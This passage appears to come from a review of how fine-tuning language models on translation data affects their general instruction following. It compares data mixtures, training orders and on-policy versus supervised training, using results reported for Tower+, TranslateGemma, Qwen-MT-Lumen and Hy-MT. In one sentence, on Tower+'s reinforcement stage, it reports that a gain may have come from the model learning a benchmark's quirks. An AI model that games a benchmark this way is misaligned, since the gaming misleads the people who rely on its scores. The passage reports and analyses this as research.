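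Zhu and colleagues' results suggested that translation data teaches a model to stop. This can matter a lot, since removing the rule about endings did the most damage in the three-rule experiment. But a translation should end once it has covered the source sentence, and a model that learned from this to match the length of its input might answer a short request for a recipe with only one line. The translation models that Rei and colleagues tested often stopped after a paragraph or two, which could be a related problem.

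Parallel data is also less likely to teach the fixed adjustments. A good translation starts with "I" whenever the source sentence requires it, so training on translations doesn't teach the model to avoid the word. Overall, the rules suggest a smaller gain from translations than from the same number of poems.

If the ability to follow instructions comes from pretraining data, the effect of translation training should depend on the base model. A model that saw few instructions in pretraining would have less of this ability to bring out, and a conventional translation system would have almost none. A recent base model that saw many instructions might already answer many requests before fine-tuning. Translation training could easily make that model worse, so the experiment would measure how much ability it keeps more than how much it gains.

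If training favours broad solutions, the outcome depends on which one is easier to learn from parallel data. Both "do what the request asks" and "translate the sentence into the language named" fit every example. The second rule is narrower, but a model that also applied it to other requests would do no worse in training. Including translation controls would make this rule less adequate, because the model would have to use more of the request.

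This would also produce a different failure from the chess model's. The players' ratings are little help in predicting the next moves, so the chess-tuned model could mostly ignore its input. A translation model can't do that, so it should be more likely to translate an unfamiliar request, or to write about the same subject in the target language, than to give the same kind of fixed response to everything. After English-to-French training, one model wrote French sentences instead of a summary, which fits this pattern of what Wang and colleagues call format specialization.

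If fine-tuning on translation mainly affects requests that the model processes similarly to translation, it should weaken control over features of the translation, such as formality, more than it weakens unrelated abilities. Scholz and colleagues found this pattern in instruction-tuned models, which lost most of their control over formality but kept more of their general abilities. This doesn't establish the cause, because they didn't measure how similarly the models processed the two kinds of request.

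The proposed run would test the role of the source sentence by training a model on translations alone, with no requests or source sentences, so that it couldn't learn to translate its input. If this model answered everyday requests better than one trained on full pairs, the close tie between source and translation would probably explain why parallel data is less effective.

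## How data mixtures and training order change the result

Developers of translation models usually mix in other tasks and train in several stages, partly so that the model keeps following instructions. A good result from such training shows that one model can have both translation and general ability, but we can't tell which stage or kind of data was responsible unless the developers also trained versions that differ in only one of these.

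Four recent models differ a lot in their data mixtures and training order: Tower+, from Rei and colleagues; TranslateGemma, from Google's translation team (*TranslateGemma Technical Report*, 2026); Alibaba's model (*Qwen-MT-Lumen at WMT2026*); and Tencent's model (*Hy-MT2*, 2026).

| Model | Starting model | Where the general instruction data went | What the developers compared |
|---|---|---|---|
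| Tower+ 9B | Gemma 2 9B | 1% of continued pretraining, most of supervised tuning | Versions with and without individual stages |
| TranslateGemma | Gemma 3 | 30% of supervised tuning | The starting model and the finished one |
| Qwen-MT-Lumen | Qwen3-14B base | Continued pretraining and supervised tuning, shares not given | The model after each stage |
| Hy-MT2 | Tencent's own pretrained model | The last stage, share not given | Finished models from several companies |

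### Tower+ stage by stage

Tower+ training began with continued pretraining, or more next-token training, on 32 billion tokens. About two-thirds of this was ordinary text and a third was parallel data, with a written request before each translation. The remaining 1% was "instruction-like" text that a program had selected from educational web pages because it resembled good instruction data, so much of it may not have consisted of requests and answers. Rei and colleagues then merged the resulting parameters with those of the original model. They report that this can improve general performance with little effect on translation.

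The supervised stage had 1.3 million examples. About 22% were translation tasks, including whole documents and requests for a formal or informal style. Most of the rest covered maths, code, question answering and other general requests. Preference training came next, partly on translations that professional linguists had corrected or compared. The last stage was reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, such as converting the dates in a translation to another format.

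To find out what each stage did, the researchers trained four versions of Gemma 2 9B. One had only the supervised stage, and the others added the remaining stages one at a time.

| Stage added | Effect on translation (XCOMET) | Effect on general tests |
|---|---|---|
| Continued pretraining, before the supervised stage | Up 0.77 points for seven major languages, up 3.3 across all languages | M-ArenaHard fell |
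| Preference training | Improved | Improved |
| Reinforcement learning | No measurable change | IFEval rose, M-ArenaHard didn't change |

The M-ArenaHard loss remained even though both versions then went through the same supervised stage, more than three-quarters of which was not about translation. Rei and colleagues call the loss slight and accept it for the sake of better translation. They also question whether future models will need continued pretraining, since base models keep getting better at other languages and continued pretraining takes far more computation than the later stages.

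This loss can't be attributed to the parallel data, because continued pretraining added twice as much ordinary text as parallel data and no version left the translations out. Rei and colleagues suspect that restarting the training was the cause. Developers often end pretraining with carefully chosen data and a gradually falling learning rate, and restarting may undo some of that work whatever the new text contains. The earlier experiment by Qorib and colleagues gives this some support, since their small model had similar scores on English questions after training with and without parallel data.

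The gain from reinforcement learning is doubtful too. Some of its training prompts were badly formatted, yet the checking program still required exact compliance. Without these prompts, reinforcement learning no longer improved on preference training alone. The original gain may have come from the model learning the benchmark's quirks.

Tower+ also applies its first two training stages to Qwen2.5 models. After these stages, Qwen2.5 7B scored higher than the larger Gemma 2 9B on M-ArenaHard, but even Qwen2.5 14B translated worse than the Gemma model. The developers' instruction-tuned versions of the 7B and 9B models differ in the same way. A recipe's final scores therefore depend heavily on the base model, so comparing Tower+ with a translation model built on a different base can't isolate the effect of the recipe.

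None of these tests varied the 22% share of translation data, so the stage comparison doesn't show whether a share of 50% or 90% would have done much more harm.

### TranslateGemma and its missing general tests

Google used 30% general instruction data in the supervised stage of TranslateGemma, to keep the model from overfitting to translation and to maintain its ability to follow instructions. The word "maintain" suggests that the team started from the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 3, though *TranslateGemma Technical Report* describes the starting checkpoints only as "released". The stage ran for 200,000 steps of 64 examples each.

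Reinforcement learning followed, using five reward signals. Four measured translation quality in some way, including how natural the text sounded. The fifth was a general reward model that Google adapted from Gemma 3's training, covering reasoning, instruction following and multilingual ability. This second stage used 10.2 million tokens, compared with 4.3 billion in the supervised stage, according to Google's download page for the model, *translategemma-27b-it*.

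The closest thing to a test of whether TranslateGemma retained Gemma 3's other abilities involves images. Gemma 3 can read text in images, but neither stage of TranslateGemma's training included any images. The team gave the models 264 images, each containing one piece of English text, and asked for a translation into German, Spanish, Russian or Chinese. MetricX is an automatic measure of translation errors, so lower scores are better, while higher scores are better for COMET.

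| Model size | Text, MetricX | Images, MetricX | Images, COMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27B | 4.04 before, 3.09 after | 2.03 before, 1.58 after | 76.1 before, 77.7 after |
| 12B | 4.86 before, 3.60 after | 2.33 before, 2.08 after | 74.9 before, 72.8 after |
| 4B | 6.97 before, 5.32 after | 2.60 before, 2.58 after | 69.1 before, 70.7 after |

The models kept the ability to read text in images, which training on millions of text-only examples might have damaged. The 12B model got worse by COMET, which is probably the fairer measure here because a version of MetricX was one of the rewards during training. These results cover only translation, so they don't show whether a model that translates a street sign correctly can also explain what the sign is for.

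The report's main results include no general text benchmark, so they don't show whether the 30% share achieved its purpose. Google makes no claims on the download page about abilities other than translation. Users can't easily test other abilities with the official prompt format, which accepts only a text or an image, plus two language codes. Google suggests that the model may respond well to other prompts, such as requests to correct an existing translation, but doesn't officially support them.

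Even if TranslateGemma and Gemma 3 were compared on general benchmarks, the result would combine the effects of the parallel data, the general data and five rewards. Controlled experiments by Scholz and colleagues better show the effect of general data alone. Mixing general data into a million translations recovered 4.2 of the 11 points that their Spanish model had lost on general tests, and only about 2 of the 39 it had lost on translation controls.

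### From 0.6% to 83% on translation instructions

Qwen-MT-Lumen started from a true base model, and its developers tested it after every training stage. Its supervised data was mostly parallel text, with smaller amounts of general instructions and of translation requests that specify a style, a glossary or a file format. A judge model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored every output from 1 to 5, once for following the instruction and once for translation quality. The table gives the share of outputs that scored at least 4.

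| Stage | Followed the instruction (%) | Good translation (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Continued pretraining and supervised tuning | 69.5 | 74.8 |
| Preference training on its own translations | 76.8 | 89.4 |
| On-policy distillation | 82.1 | 91.3 |
| Automatic checks and repairs | 83.4 | 92.0 |

The jump from 0.6% to 69.5% may not reflect a new ability. The base model produced a good translation only 1% of the time (second column), although base models of this kind translate reasonably well once the task is clear. It was probably continuing the prompts instead of responding to them. Zhu and colleagues needed only 32 sentence pairs to get a base model past that problem, so plain parallel data might have produced part of the jump. The judge also counted writing in the right language and adding nothing to the translation as following the instruction, and a model can learn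 both from ordinary sentence pairs.

*Qwen-MT-Lumen at WMT2026* doesn't include a version trained on the parallel data alone, so it's unclear how much of the 69.5% came from the special instruction examples. It also doesn't separate continued pretraining from supervised tuning.

In the next stage, the model wrote eight translations of each text. The judge rated them for meaning and grammar, and the model learned to prefer the higher-rated ones. Instruction following rose by 7.3 points even though the ratings did not measure it, perhaps because better translations have fewer obvious failures. The same judge produced the scores in the table, so some of the improvement may reflect its biases.

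On-policy distillation doesn't have that weakness, because the judge played no part in it. The 14B model wrote a response, then learned to match the probabilities that a frozen 32B model from the same family gave for each next token. The developers added this stage because the model still made mistakes with style, terminology and format. The stage brought the share of followed instructions to 82.1%. The final row comes from software that looks for broken output, such as missing lines or damaged file structure, and repairs it, with no further training.

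These results are cumulative, so they show what each stage added after the ones before it. Distillation might have had a larger or smaller effect if it had come straight after supervised tuning. The developers report no general benchmarks, so it is unclear whether the model can still do anything other than translate.

Tencent has taken a similar approach. *HY-MT1.5 Technical Report* (2025) describes on-policy distillation from a 7B translation model to a 1.8B one, using about a million texts without reference translations. For the next generation, described in *Hy-MT2*, Tencent trained a pretrained model on roughly a trillion tokens of translation-related data and then used several teachers at once. Specialised translation models corrected the student's translations, while Tencent's general instruction-tuned model corrected its responses to other requests. This is a direct attempt to give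 a translation model general instruction following at the end of its training. However, *Hy-MT2* reports only translation tests, as does *Hy-MT3* (2026), whose 30B model scored 86.66 on IFMTBench, up from 83.35 for its predecessor.

### When translations accompany general instructions

Other developers add translations to general instruction data to improve a model's answers in languages other than English, as BayLing and CrossLlama do with Llama models. Such improvements are easy to mistake for evidence that translation data teaches instruction following.

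Suppose researchers train four versions of a base model and measure how often each gives a useful answer to a question in Spanish. The numbers in this example are invented.

| | No translations | With translations |
|---|---|---|
| No general instructions | 5% | 6% |
| General instructions in English | 30% | 40% |

In the bottom row, translations add ten points. The model has learned from the English instructions to answer questions, and the translations help it do the same in Spanish. In the top row, where the model is fine-tuned on translations alone, they add one point because the model has little question-answering ability to carry over. A paper that reports only the bottom row would be right to say that translations help, but its result wouldn't show how much they help without the English instructions.

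Fine-tuning on another narrow task, school maths, produced this kind of gap. In *How Abilities in Large Language Models are Affected by Supervised Fine-tuning Data*, Dong, Yuan and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned the original LLaMA models on school maths, code and general conversations. A 7B model trained on all three scored 5.76 out of 10 on MT-Bench, while the same model trained on maths alone scored 2.53.

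### General instructions before, after or together with narrow training

Dong and colleagues mainly studied how the amount and mix of training data affect a model, but they also compared training orders. They trained one version on all the data mixed together and another on maths and code first, then general conversations. They also tried a compromise that kept 1/256 of the maths and code data in the second stage.

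| Training | Maths, 7B (%) | MT-Bench, 7B | Maths, 33B (%) | MT-Bench, 33B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General conversations only | 11.1 | 5.88 | 26.1 | 6.63 |
| Maths only | 49.1 | 2.53 | 57.9 | 3.18 |
| Everything mixed | 47.5 | 5.76 | 56.7 | 6.07 |
| Maths and code, then general | 32.6 | 6.02 | 44.2 | 6.43 |
| The same, with a small sample kept in the second stage | 41.9 | 6.08 | 56.4 | 6.73 |

Models did best on whatever they were trained on last. When general conversations followed the narrow training, MT-Bench scores were about as high as without the narrow training, but the 7B model's maths score fell by a third. Mixing all the data together preserved maths scores but lowered the 33B model's MT-Bench score by about half a point. Keeping a few narrow examples in the second stage recovered most of the lost maths score without lowering MT-Bench scores.

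If translation behaves like maths, a model that lost its general abilities through translation training should regain most of them after a round of instruction tuning. Including a small sample of sentence pairs in that round should preserve its ability to translate. The round might not need to be long, since Dong and colleagues found in separate runs that general ability appeared with around a thousand conversations and improved only slowly after that.

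Dong and colleagues also kept about 1,500 general conversations in the mixture while varying the amount of maths and code from 1/256 of the available data up to all of it, and MT-Bench scores hardly moved. This suggests that a fixed number of general examples can preserve general ability even when there is much more narrow data. But Scholz and colleagues' models trained on mixtures with 800 general examples still lost several points on general tests, and a million translations is far more data than the maths and code sets. Dong and colleagues' code scores were also more sensitive to the proportions than their maths scores, apparently because the general conversations contained some code. Translation scores could be similarly sensitive if users' conversations include requests for translations.

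In Tower+, general tuning came after continued pretraining but didn't fully repair the damage, which partly contradicts the idea that the last training stage determines the result. The most likely reason is scale, since training on billions of tokens can change a model in ways that a supervised stage doesn't reverse, whereas Dong and colleagues' narrow stage was itself only supervised tuning.

They didn't try training on general instructions first and narrow data last, the order that matters most for an existing assistant. Scholz and colleagues and Wu and colleagues both used that order when they trained instruction-tuned models on translation. General scores fell in both cases, which fits the pattern. However, neither group trained a second model on the same data in the opposite order. A clean test would train copies of one base model on the same sentence pairs and general instructions,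 in both orders and mixed together. Even the order of two small components can matter, as it did when Wang and colleagues trained a soft prompt before the model itself.

### Learning from the model's own outputs

All three orders assume ordinary supervised tuning, where the responses come from somewhere else. In on-policy training, a model learns from responses it has just written. (A "policy" in reinforcement learning is whatever chooses the outputs, in this case the model.) At each step the current model translates a sentence, often several times, and a program, a judge model or a larger teacher evaluates the results. The optimiser then makes the better translations more likely, and the updated model writes the translations for the next step.

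This should do less damage because a sentence usually has more than one good translation. Suppose a model mostly uses one correct translation, sometimes uses another, and sometimes makes a mistake. The human reference is the second correct translation. The probabilities below are invented.

| Output | Before training | After on-policy training | After supervised training on the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
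| The model's usual translation (correct) | 60% | 74% | 4% |
| The reference translation (correct) | 20% | 25% | 95% |
| A mistake | 20% | 1% | 1% |

Both methods make the model right 99% of the time. On-policy training only removes the mistake and leaves the two correct versions in nearly the same proportion. Supervised training also forces the model to give up its usual wording, which had nothing wrong with it. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the probabilities have moved:

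KL = Σ p_before(y) log [p_before(y) / p_after(y)]

The sum is over the possible outputs y. With natural logarithms, it is 0.43 for the on-policy version and 1.91 for the supervised one.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, argue that a tuned model's divergence from the original on the new task predicts forgetting. They trained many versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on maths, science questions or the use of software tools, and tested them on six general benchmarks, including IFEval. Reinforcement learning improved the new task and left the general scores almost unchanged. Supervised tuning reached similar scores on the new task only by losing general ability. The divergence accounted for about 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models, and for 96% in a small network that classified images.

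The small network also allowed a test of whether reinforcement learning itself protects against forgetting. The researchers worked out which correct labels would move the network least and used those for supervised training. The resulting network forgot even less than the one trained with reinforcement learning, so closeness to the original model seems to matter more than the algorithm. Research on models that process both images and text suggests the same. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) reports that supervised tuning on answers generated during reinforcement learning matched the performance of reinforcement learning and greatly reduced forgetting.

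*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods on larger instruction-tuned models. The supervised versions trained on correct answers generated by Llama-3.3-70B. "Gain" is the improvement on the training task in percentage points, and "loss" is the average drop on other tasks, so a negative loss is an improvement.

| Model and training task | Supervised: gain | Supervised: loss | Reinforcement learning: gain | Reinforcement learning: loss |
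|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, checkable instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, exam questions | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, checkable instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, exam questions | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, arithmetic puzzles | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

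How much a model forgets during supervised fine-tuning depends partly on the training settings. Lowering the learning rate tenfold reduced forgetting, but the models learned less of the new task, even with more passes over the data.

Chen and colleagues traced the cause to training on answers from the current model. Reinforcement learning often also includes a penalty for moving away from the original model, but removing it made little difference in most of their runs. Generating all the answers once, before training, didn't prevent severe forgetting. Generating a new set at the start of each pass through the data largely did, and it takes much less compute than doing so at every step. Unlike Shenfeld and colleagues, they found that divergence from the original model didn't always predict how much a model forgot.

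Chen and colleagues and Wu and colleagues both used text that models had written before training, but for different purposes, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. Chen and colleagues' models had to learn the new task from their own answers, and answers generated in advance failed. In Wu and colleagues' rationale method, models learned to translate from human references, and the comments they had written beforehand were included to keep them writing ordinary prose. This preserved most of their general ability.

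One result from translation fits poorly with the divergence explanation. Scholz and colleagues tested a penalty on this divergence, applied to the translation examples, and it recovered only 2 of the 11 points lost on general tests. They suggest it recovered so little because it left the model free to change on other kinds of request. The penalty may also have been too weak to change the divergence much, but they didn't report how far each model had diverged. Measuring this for each of their eleven methods would help to settle the question, and would need no new training if they have kept the models.

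There is little direct evidence from translation apart from Su and colleagues' Tibetan–Chinese model, which kept more reading comprehension after reinforcement learning than after supervised tuning. Scholz and colleagues also cite a study that found substantial forgetting during reinforcement learning on a series of tasks with images, so on-policy training doesn't always prevent forgetting. None of the comparisons they cite tested whether a model still follows requests for formality, gender or length.

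On-policy training might better preserve a model's ability to follow requests for formal or informal address. Reference translations tend to favour one form, so supervised training pushes a model towards it whatever the user asks for. An on-policy reward that accepts both forms wouldn't do this. But many automatic scores compare a translation with a reference, and a reward based on one of those could push the model towards the same form again.

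On-policy training is also hard to use on a base model that rarely translates when asked. Qwen-MT-Lumen's starting model produced a good translation about once in a hundred attempts, which would leave very little to reinforce. Developers therefore tend to start with supervised tuning. Any general instruction following that translation data brings out would probably first appear at that stage.
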